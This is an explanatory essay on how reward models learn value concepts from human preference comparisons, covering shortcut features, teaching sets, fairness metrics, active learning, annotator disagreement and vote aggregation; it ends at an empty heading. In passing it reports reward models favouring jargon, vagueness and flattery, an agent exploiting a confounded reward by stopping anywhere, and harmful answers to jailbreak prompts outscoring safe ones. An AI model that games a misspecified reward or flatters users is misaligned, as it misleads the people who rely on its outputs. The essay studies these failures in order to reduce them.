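A language reward model reads text instead of a list of features, so finding out what it relies on takes an experiment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five properties of answers one at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each property, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to add the property, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers checked four open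 reward models against the majority verdict.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The figure was above 50%, worse than chance, for jargon and vagueness. It was only about 15% for lists, because people chose lists nearly as often as the models did. The models chose flattering answers no more often than people did, but on different questions, so they still disagreed with people on about 40% of those pairs.

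The training data contained only weak versions of these shortcuts. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four models, annotators chose the answer with lists 65.5% of the time when the other had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Even a tilt that slight can reduce the training loss across tens of thousands of pairs, so the network can learn to use it. On the edited pairs, the five properties had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the models' choices.

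Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured what a reward model relies on without editing its inputs. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the ones developers wanted the model to learn. The researchers then fitted the reward model's scores with the equation

score = (a constant for the pair) + β₁ · (feature 1 present) + β₂ · (feature 2 present) + …

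Each β is a feature imprint, the number of points a feature adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues applied this to two versions of a small open reward model, one trained without the Anthropic comparisons and one with them. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the comparisons moved the model towards the intended concept. But the second version still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the first version had ranked correctly. Some of these failures are probably due to mistakes in the human labels, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong, compared with 86% of those that both got right.

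The method can't separate features that always occur together, and it measures only the features someone has listed. If GPT-4 Turbo labels a text "harmless" whenever nobody in it gets hurt, a large imprint is equally good evidence for every reading of "harm" that agrees with those labels.

### The smallest set of cases that teaches a concept

Suppose a developer knows the rival meanings and can use any cases. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) works out how few cases a helpful teacher needs in this situation. A teaching sequence for a concept is a list of labelled cases that fits that concept and none of the other candidates. The teaching dimension of a set of candidates is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the candidate that needs the most cases.

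The three readings of "harm" have the following shortest sequences:

- **Actual injury without consent:** the tattoo, labelled "no harm". Both other readings call it harm.
- **Raised risk of injury:** the near miss, labelled "harm". Both other readings call it no harm.
- **Actual injury:** the tattoo, labelled "harm", and the near miss, labelled "no harm". The tattoo alone would leave the risk reading in play, and the near miss alone would leave the consent reading.

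The teaching dimension is therefore two, and none of the sequences includes an assault.

Singling out the right meaning from three candidates never takes more than two cases, because each of the two rivals differs from it on at least one case. In general, the teaching dimension of N candidates is at most N − 1. Goldman and Kearns show that it can be that high with an example in which one concept covers every case and each of the others leaves out a single case. Teaching the concept that covers every case takes a label for each possible exception, while any of the others can be taught with one label, for the case it leaves out.

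Plain injury is the hardest of the three readings to teach, for much the same reason. Many value concepts may likewise combine a simple rule with a list of excuses that may or may not count. Suppose there are twenty possible excuses for injuring someone, such as consent, self-defence and medical need, and at most one of them counts. One case is then enough to teach any reading that allows an excuse, but teaching the reading that allows none takes twenty. If any combination of excuses might count, every reading takes twenty cases.

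Irrelevant features add little to the number of cases needed to teach a rule. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives the teaching dimension for rules that require several features at once as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, where r of the n features are relevant. If harm requires injury and a lack of consent, and eighteen other features, such as the place and the time of day, make no difference, four cases are enough. The first two are both harmful and have only injury and lack of consent in common, which shows that none of the other eighteen features is necessary. The third copies the first but removes the injury, and the fourth copies the first but adds consent. Neither of these is harmful, so both conditions are necessary.

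*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out a limitation of the theory, which assumes a learner that drops every candidate that conflicts with a label and keeps all the others. A neural network learns one reading and may not switch to another after two labels. Unreliable annotators also increase the number of labels needed. In the earlier example, annotators choose the uneventful evening with probability 0.88 if the other event counts as harm and 0.5 if it doesn't. Suppose sixteen annotators judge the tattoo, and the developer treats it as harm if at least twelve of them choose the uneventful evening. The chance of a wrong conclusion is then below 4%, whether or not the tattoo counts as harm. Using sixteen annotators for the near miss as well brings the total to 32 judgements instead of two.

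### How long it takes to meet a rare case

Thirty-two judgements are cheap if someone writes the two cases, but waiting for suitable cases to turn up can be expensive. Catching a candidate that errs on 5% of cases took 59 random comparisons. By the same reasoning, the number of random draws needed for a 95% chance of meeting a kind of case that makes up a share f of the data is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f),

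which is close to 3/f when f is small. A kind of case that occurs once in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 draws. A test set of 1,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing no such case at all.

Annotators are unreliable, so one judgement of a diagnostic case is weak evidence for either meaning. If such a case appears once in every 1,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 23,000 random comparisons to be 95% sure of collecting sixteen examples. That is about 1,400 times as many as if the developer wrote the case and had it judged sixteen times. Many diagnostic cases are probably rarer than one in 1,000, because few comparisons in public datasets depend on values.

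### Two meanings of fairness

For fairness, simple arithmetic can show which cases tell rival meanings apart. Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who are likely to reoffend. Some people consider the tool fair if a flag means the same in every group, so that its precision (the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend) is equal across groups. Others consider it fair if its false positive rate (the share of people who won't reoffend but are flagged anyway, out of all who won't reoffend) is equal across groups.

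In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova showed that any such tool obeys the identity

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and the miss rate is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag. The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people, each with 80% precision and a 20% miss rate.

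| | Group with a base rate of 50% | Group with a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is fair by the first definition, but people who won't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other. When the base rates differ and the miss rates are equal, only a tool that never flags anyone by mistake can satisfy both definitions.

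If both groups had the same base rate, the two columns would be identical. With equal miss rates as well, the groups would have equal precision if and only if they had equal false positive rates. An annotator could therefore judge thousands of such tools without revealing which definition of fairness they hold.

To tell the two meanings apart, annotators could compare the tool in the table with one that has the same miss rates but equal false positive rates in both groups. If that false positive rate is 10%, the second tool wrongly flags 130 people instead of 140, and an annotator might prefer it simply because it is more accurate. At 10.8%, both tools wrongly flag 140 people, and the second tool's precision is 88% in the first group and 65% in the second. An annotator who takes fairness to mean equal precision should then choose the first tool, and one who takes it to mean equal false positive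 rates should choose the second.

Court data can be used to compare rival meanings of fairness. In the data Chouldechova studied, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

People might also define fairness as using the same threshold for everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates this for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold, the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates were 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold brought both its error rates to about 27%, close to those of the first group. By Chouldechova's identity, it also cut that group's precision from 68.5% to about 54%. An annotator who objects to the change may care about precision or about having a single threshold, and another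 case would be needed to tell which.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2019 survey that used comparisons of this sort to study what people mean by fairness. Participants compared the predictions of different algorithms, and the researchers inferred which notion of fairness best fitted each person's choices.

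### Training on edited pairs

Two of the four cases that taught "injury without consent" were copies of another case with one thing changed. Developers can also train reward models on edited answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given property, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer to the edited one.

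The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and average RewardBench scores hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models had not overvalued lists or flattery.

The design makes overcorrection likely. In every new pair, the property appears only in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalize lists rather than ignore them. To train it to ignore them, a developer would have to add lists to the winning answers just as often. Edited pairs also require someone to decide on the correct label in advance. That is easy for pointless jargon, but for consent, the correct label may be what the developer hoped to learn from annotators.

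### Letting an algorithm choose the comparisons

In active learning, an algorithm picks the comparisons whose labels should teach the reward model most. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, each comparison adds

d · dᵀ · P(1 − P)

to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the weights. Here d is the list of differences between the two answers' features, and P is the probability that the annotator chooses the first answer. A comparison is therefore informative, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, if the answers differ widely and the outcome is far from certain.

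This measure favours comparisons that separate confounded features. Suppose answers differ only in danger and curtness, and in each of 100 pairs one answer is one unit higher in both. If P is 0.5 each time, every entry of the two-by-two matrix is 25, and its determinant is 25 × 25 − 25 × 25 = 0. The data determine only the sum of the two weights, and another hundred such pairs would leave the determinant at zero. One pair that differs only in curtness adds 0.25 to a single entry and raises the determinant to 25 × 25.25 − 25 × 25 = 6.25, so an algorithm that maximises the determinant will choose that pair.

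Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. They computed the features from the last layer of the reward model being trained. The two rules that maximise the determinant gave the best and most stable results. Both worked better with small batches and retraining after each batch. All eight rules became more efficient when the algorithm could also compare answers to different prompts.

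Picking the comparisons about which the reward model is least certain is simpler, but it can miss a diagnostic case. Suppose the three readings of "harm" are equally likely. They predict 0.88, 0.5 and 0.88 for the tattoo, which average 0.75. The expected information from one label is the entropy of that average minus the average entropy of the three predictions, or about 0.12 bits. All three readings predict 0.5 for a pair of equally uneventful evenings, so that pair looks more uncertain than the tattoo, but its label carries no information about which reading is right. An algorithm must track several candidate readings to tell the two situations apart.

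Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used this approach at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their reward model has several scoring layers, and disagreement among them measures its uncertainty. The algorithm uses this uncertainty to select which answers to compare, and it updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched conventional training on 200,000. They report that earlier methods reduced the number of choices needed by a factor of two to five. They also project, by extrapolation, a thousandfold reduction at a million choices.

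Part of the tenfold saving comes from the continual updating, because the conventional method compared only answers from the original language model. The experiment also reveals little about rival meanings, because a single large reward model simulated all the choices and the prompts were about subjects such as writing, coding and science.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, aimed comparisons at known gaps in what a robot had learned from demonstrations. For example, a person showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The method identifies the features the person neglected and discards what the robot inferred about them. It keeps the weights of well-taught features and sets those of irrelevant ones close to zero. The most informative comparisons then concern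 the neglected features.

In simulations, this method achieved 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions, and 30.8% more after four in the most favourable setting. In a study with twelve participants, the robot learned more when it also told them which feature it was unsure about. In simulations with a longer series of questions, however, these explanations could hinder learning, because people who attend only to the neglected feature reveal nothing about how to weigh it against the others. The method also discards a good estimate if it wrongly classes a feature as neglected.

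Active learning may suit moral judgements less well than robot tasks. Keswani and colleagues simulated people with moral preferences, such as which of two patients should get a kidney. One form of active learning needed fewer questions than random selection when the simulated people were inconsistent only on close calls. The advantage disappeared when the simulated people followed a rule that the learner could not represent well, such as a decision tree when the learner allowed only weighted sums. When there were many features and people changed their preferences drastically partway through, active learning did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. It had chosen its later questions partly from answers that no longer applied.

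### Rival meanings that nobody has listed

All these methods search within a set of possibilities that someone has supplied. A teaching sequence requires a list of candidate meanings, and an edited pair requires a named feature. The Fisher information can only favor a difference that the network's features represent. Measuring disagreement among several scoring layers has the same limit, because the layers share one network and one dataset. If they have all learned to equate harm with injury, they will all score the tattoo as harmful, and the algorithm will have no basis for selecting it for labeling.

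*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested active learning on confounded data in small grid worlds. In some, an agent must carry a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops, so in recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal, still water coincides with success. A reward model can therefore learn to reward still water, and an agent trained on its scores can then stop anywhere. Two standard active-learning methods often did no better than ordinary comparisons.

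Chen and colleagues' method inserts each new recording into a complete ranking of the earlier ones, so the new recording is compared with every earlier one. The method had a higher average return than the others on five of six tasks, mainly because fewer of its training runs resulted in the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, because there were only five runs per task.

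Optimising against a reward model can expose a misreading that nobody had imagined, because anyone who watches a robot arm spin can see that something is wrong. Tien and colleagues tried to make use of this. After each round of training, they recorded the current robot ten times, compared the new recordings with one another and with the old ones, and trained the reward model further. After fifty rounds, the reward model still did very well on test pairs and the robot still performed badly. The method might work better with more recordings per round, but it also depends on a judge who recognises the failure. An annotator who would notice a spinning arm might see nothing wrong with a pleasant story in which a drunk driver gets everyone home safely.

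Random sampling can find kinds of cases that nobody thought to list, which is a good reason to spend part of the annotation budget on random cases when an algorithm chooses the rest. But one surprising label in 3,000 looks just like an annotator's mistake. It will only reveal a new interpretation of the concept if someone notices it and asks more people about the same case.

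## When annotators mean different things by the same word

Asking more people about a surprising case won't always settle it, because they can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to tattoo himself at home, and annotators must pick the more respectful of two responses. One annotator thinks respect means leaving people to make their own choices. Another thinks it means caring about their wellbeing. The dataset records both annotators' choices in the same form, so it doesn't show that they answered different questions.

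*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats such differences in meaning as hidden context, which it defines as anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Other examples include the annotator's identity, the instruction they followed and facts that only they could see. The definition also covers random label noise, so finding hidden context in a dataset doesn't by itself show that annotators mean different things by the same word.

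### How training counts the votes

Take three responses to the question about tattoos. A gives the instructions, B recommends a professional studio, and C refuses to discuss it. Suppose annotators never make mistakes, and 60% of them understand respect as deference to choice and rank A over B over C. The other 40% understand it as concern for welfare and rank B over C over A.

| Response | Chance of beating A | Chance of beating B | Chance of beating C | Average |
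|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (instructions) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (studio) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (refusal) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The last column is the Borda count, a score used in voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts if it has unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random and the network can give each response any score. B therefore ranks first. If C is left out of the data, A ranks first because it beats B by 60 to 40.

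Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the scores follow the same order as the Borda counts. At the minimum of the training loss, its slope with respect to every score is zero. For each response, this slope is proportional to the average difference between its predicted and actual chances of winning, so its average predicted chance must equal its average actual chance. A higher score always means a higher average predicted chance, and therefore a higher average actual chance, which is what the Borda count measures.

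However, only the averages have to match, so predictions for particular pairs can be badly wrong. In the example, the trained model scores B 0.31 points above A and 1.55 above C. It therefore predicts that A beats B 42% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. Collecting more comparisons makes the 42% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 60%.

The average also depends on how often each response appears among the candidates. If A and B are equally common, B overtakes A once C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates. A language model that often refuses could therefore shift the learned meaning of "respect" from deference to concern, even if no annotator changed their mind. Including several wordings of the same refusal among the candidates has the same effect. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but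 someone must still decide which responses count as near-duplicates.

Annotators can't choose a response that never appears among the candidates. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among responses that expressed different values, such as secular or traditional ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models matched 41% of these preferences, and four responses sampled in the ordinary way included a traditional one 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers then had GPT-4o choose responses according to a given value and trained language models on its choices. Models trained with ordinary candidates expressed the value hardly more than before,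 but those trained with diverse candidates beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

The winner also depends on how developers prepare the labels. Many take a majority vote on each pair before training to remove noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it comes first with or without C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws on two centuries of voting theory and treats Borda's failure to pick a response that wins all its contests as a known defect. But nobody ranks B last, which counts in its favour.

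Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A falsely report that they prefer C to B, the averages become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and A wins.

Neither rule accounts for how much a response matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning it annoys each richer student by one point and benefits each poorer student by twenty, and 80% of users are richer, the average benefit is 3.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The researchers prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The order can be recovered if hidden context adds the same well-behaved spread of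 opinion to every response, which is plausible for momentary lapses but not for the grant.

### A spread of scores, or a score for each person

One remedy is to stop forcing a single number on each response. In distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model gives each response a bell curve of scores with mean μ and standard deviation s. It then predicts that A beats B with probability

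Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. In both versions, r² is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. The rest is variation within responses, which the researchers attribute to hidden context.

One test of the method used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Merging the two sets hides which instruction applied. The version of the method that uses bell curves gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the mixture. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture by giving it the lowest r², but their values differ so much that r² is better for comparing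 datasets than for measuring how much people disagree.

The researchers also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary scores | 52.4% | 72.6% |
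| Harmlessness only, ordinary scores | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Mixture, ordinary scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mixture, categorical, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Mixture, categorical, lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each response by the bottom of its range of scores, since using the mean of the same distribution did worse than using ordinary scores. A harmful but useful answer scores high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness, so its range is wide and its bottom is low. The hidden context was easy to detect here because two opposed instructions each applied to about half the data. A minority reading of "harm" within the harmlessness data would be much harder to detect. A wide range could also mean either that annotators hold two firm views or that they answer carelessly.

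Other methods try to separate the views. *MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley-Terry models at once, one for each hidden subgroup of annotators, with weights that depend on the prompt. Low-rank reward modelling, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, learns a few shared scoring functions and a set of weights for each person. A new annotator then needs to make very few comparisons, because the model only has to learn that person's weights. If one function scored deference and another scored concern, an annotator's choice between A and B would reveal a good deal about their weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a model can infer a new person's reward function from a few example choices in its input.

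These savings may be smallest for people with unusual views. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predicting individual annotators made larger errors for those who disagreed more with the others. The effect was modest, about 0.02 in normalised squared error for each standard deviation of disagreement, but it appeared across the datasets. A personal score also does not settle what a chatbot should do when its answer affects somebody else, as when a user asks for help writing an insult.

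### What datasets that identify annotators show

To study this, researchers need to know who made each judgement. Zhang and colleagues compare three preference datasets, including their own, Community Alignment. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) describes three more datasets, which contain ratings instead of comparisons. The newest dataset in the table is from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, for which Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited participants in the United States and Germany.

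| Dataset | Subject | People | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | helpfulness, harmlessness | 115 | 169,352 comparisons, published without identities |
| PRISM | conversations, many about values | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | general requests, five countries | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons, with ten or more annotators on 2,582 prompts |
| DICES-350 | safety of chatbot conversations | 123 | all 123 people rated all 350 conversations |
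| D3code | offensiveness, 21 countries | 4,309 | ratings of 4,554 items |
| Stanford toxicity data | social media comments | 17,280 | five ratings for each of 107,620 comments |
| Ali and colleagues | toxicity, stereotyping and three other qualities | 1,095 | 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses |

HH-RLHF has six times as many comparisons as PRISM but less than a tenth as many annotators. In both datasets, each prompt went to only one annotator, so neither can show directly whether two people would judge the same pair alike.

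Ali and colleagues gave their participants definitions of all five qualities, and people who rated the same response still disagreed in 85.3% of cases. This figure overstates the disagreement because it counts even a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale as a disagreement. Three people answering at random would disagree in 96% of cases. A better guide is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, alpha was between 0.33 and 0.44 when calculated separately for women, men, liberals, conservatives, Black participants and White participants.

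Ratings also differed between groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. But agreement within groups was low, so an annotator's sex or politics is a poor predictor of how that annotator will rate a response.

Reward models match some groups' preferences better than others'. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the choices of PRISM participants. The gap in agreement between the best-matched and worst-matched groups ranged from 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion and from 0.8 to 5.6 for gender. Comparing extremes exaggerates the gaps when some groups are small, but the religious differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine models.

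Ali and colleagues found that training a language model on every annotator's rating, including those that disagreed, reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on majority verdicts. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since keeping one verdict per response leaves only about a third as many labels. The study also relied on an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

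### How many judges, as opposed to comparisons

Suppose J annotators, drawn at random from the population that matters, each judge similar cases m times. The expected squared error of their average verdict is then

τ²/J + ω²/(J · m),

where τ² is the variance between people's settled views and ω² is the variance of one person's answers from one occasion to the next. Asking the same people more questions reduces only the second term. If people differ in what they mean, the first term sets a floor that only more people can lower.

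In the example about tattoos, A ranks above B if more than two thirds of annotators favour deference. The true share is 60%, but in a random sample of 115 people, the number who worked on HH-RLHF, there is roughly an 8% chance that the share exceeds two thirds. In that case, the reward model would learn the wrong order for that population, even if each of the 115 made a million comparisons. With 1,500 people, the chance is negligible. A larger sample doesn't help if recruitment is biased, as it probably is when most annotators come from a few crowdwork platforms.

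A second comparison from the same annotator can be more informative than one from a new annotator. Halpern and colleagues discuss two populations that split evenly between two responses. In one, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. In the other, half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these populations, because both produce a 50% split. If each person judges two similar pairs, an indifferent person's answers will match about half the time and a committed person's nearly always. Halpern and colleagues survey theorems showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in a population and their proportions. This requires a dataset that links each person's answers, though it doesn't need their names.

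Most experiments that vary the number of raters and the number of items separately are about testing AI models. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings from patterns in real datasets to find out when a test could reliably distinguish a good model from a slightly worse one. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed budget, it could be more reliable to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings on each. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita and colleagues found that for every dataset, 1,000 ratings in total were enough on at least one measure, nearly always with more than ten people rating each item.

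Those simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) kept track of people who rated many items. On DICES, the smallest reliable designs used 1,000 to 5,000 ratings, with 40 or 100 people per item. On the Stanford toxicity data, one person per item was often enough, but accounting for repeated raters multiplied the number of ratings needed by two to five. Ignoring that the same people rated many items therefore makes a dataset look more informative than it is.

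*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) gives the opposite advice, because one rating for each of many documents produced more stable results than two ratings for each of half as many. This doesn't really contradict the other findings, since a second rating still reveals little about the range of opinion on an item. For training data, Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lin and others, who also favour more items with a single label each. That makes sense when each item has a correct answer, because a network can average out errors across similar items, but it makes less sense when annotators mean different things by the same label, because the network averages out those differences too.

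None of these experiments trained reward models on equal numbers of comparisons from, say, ten, a hundred and a thousand people. Community Alignment has enough annotators for such an experiment. Until someone runs it, the formula gives a reason to recruit more people but no general figure for how many. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning extra annotators to items likely to divide opinion. Its models could partly predict disagreement from the item alone, but they often underestimated it on items where people took opposite sides, which most need the extra annotators.

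### Contested concepts or unclear instructions

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes about words are genuine and reasonable but have no final answer. One of his examples was democracy, a word people use to praise an achievement with several parts, such as the power to remove a government, equality among citizens and active participation in public life. People weigh these parts differently, and each side can give good reasons but can't prove the other wrong. Gallie thought the rivals still share a concept because they all look back to the same admired examples.

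Fairness fits this description well, since equal precision and equal false positive rates can both reasonably be called fair and often can't be achieved together. Respect fits too. Harm is less clear, because almost everyone applies the word to an unprovoked assault, and the disputes are mostly about consent, risk and offence. If a concept is contested in the way Gallie describes, no amount of data will reveal a single correct meaning, but a developer can still learn how many people hold each reading and which cases they disagree on.

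Researchers in AI evaluation have reached a similar view without relying on Gallie. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that rating criteria often allow several valid interpretations, which undermines the practice of giving each item one correct label. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 papers and concluded that practitioners often treat human values as stable, universal and objective.

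Some disagreement comes from inexperience or vague instructions rather than from different concepts. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator's agreement with them was barely better than chance. A lower threshold for using the label, or less training, explains the gap more simply than a different understanding of stigma, although one person is weak evidence.

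Differences in annotators' thresholds matter less for comparisons than for ratings. Two annotators may disagree about whether a remark is bad enough to count as stigma, yet agree on which of two remarks is worse. Datasets of ratings such as DICES may therefore overstate how much annotators would disagree on the comparisons used to train a reward model.

A developer can distinguish the two explanations by asking annotators again. Careless annotators should contradict themselves when they see the same pair a week later, which would make ω² large. Disagreement caused by unclear instructions should shrink once annotators have a definition, examples and time to discuss. If people are consistent, understand the instructions and still disagree over something identifiable, such as whether consent matters, they probably mean different things. Ali and colleagues found disagreement even though they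 provided definitions, which suggests that participants meant different things, but each participant rated only five responses, so the study is weak evidence about what practice or discussion would have changed.

If annotators disagree mainly because of errors, the developer should train them, pay for more time on each pair and take majority votes on difficult ones. If the concept is contested, a majority vote destroys information that the developer needs. The developer should instead spend the budget on having a wide range of people each judge several diagnostic cases, with candidate responses that suit every known reading of the concept. Somebody must also choose the population and the rule for combining its views, because Borda, Copeland and a personal score for each user can give different answers from the same comparisons.

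Developers seldom know in advance which explanation applies, and for most value concepts both will be partly true. They can prepare for either by giving many annotators the same set of pairs, repeating some of the pairs, and storing every answer under a pseudonym. Storing every answer preserves individual views that can't be recovered from majority verdicts, and developers can still take a majority vote later.

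## What the reward model brings from pretraining

Even a dataset that preserves every annotator's answers supplies only part of what a reward model learns. The rest comes from the base model, which has already learned to predict an enormous amount of text, including arguments about harm, fairness and respect. Training on preference comparisons therefore mostly selects and weights distinctions that the base model already represents. This can greatly reduce the preference data needed, but where the comparisons leave a question open, the base model's existing tendencies determine the score.

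### Concepts as directions

As a language model processes a text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so a text that involves more harm lies further along the direction for harm. Researchers look for such a direction with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that they train to separate, for example, harmful texts from harmless ones. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the weights of separately trained probes to see how moral concepts relate to one another. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn, during pretraining, the distinctions between broad kinds of moral concern found in human-labelled text. A successful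 probe for harm shows that the numbers contain information about harm, but not that the model separates harmful texts from harmless ones at the same point as annotators would.

The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. If the base model already has one direction in those activations for injury and another for injury without consent, a few examples that distinguish the two could settle how much weight each should get. If no direction tracks consent, training has to change the earlier layers until one does, which presumably takes far more data.

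Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained their early reward models first on ordinary text, then on public comparisons from sources such as StackExchange and Reddit, and last on human feedback. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was one hundredth of its first-phase value in the last phase. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) had found that the middle phase significantly reduced the human feedback needed.

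The counting argument from learning theory gives an idea of what a head start is worth. With about a million equally plausible meanings, 337 random comparisons were enough to guarantee an error rate below 5%. Suppose instead that pretraining makes some meanings more plausible than others, and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to one. A learner that picks the most plausible meaning compatible with all the verdicts then needs

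n = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

comparisons, where P is the weight of the true meaning. If P is one in ten, n falls to 106. If P is one in a billion, because the base model strongly favours other readings, n rises to 474.

The weights matter more when the comparisons can't distinguish the candidates. Suppose that, after pretraining, "harm" is nine times as likely to be read as any injury than as injury without consent. Comparisons about assaults leave that ratio at nine to one, but judgements about the tattoo change it. If annotators do care about consent, each tattoo judgement divides the ratio by about 1.5 on average, so five are enough to make the two readings equally likely. Even a ratio of 999 to one would take only about sixteen. These figures assume an ideal learner that follows Bayes' rule, and neural network training resembles that only loosely.

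### Learning from a thousand pairs or fewer

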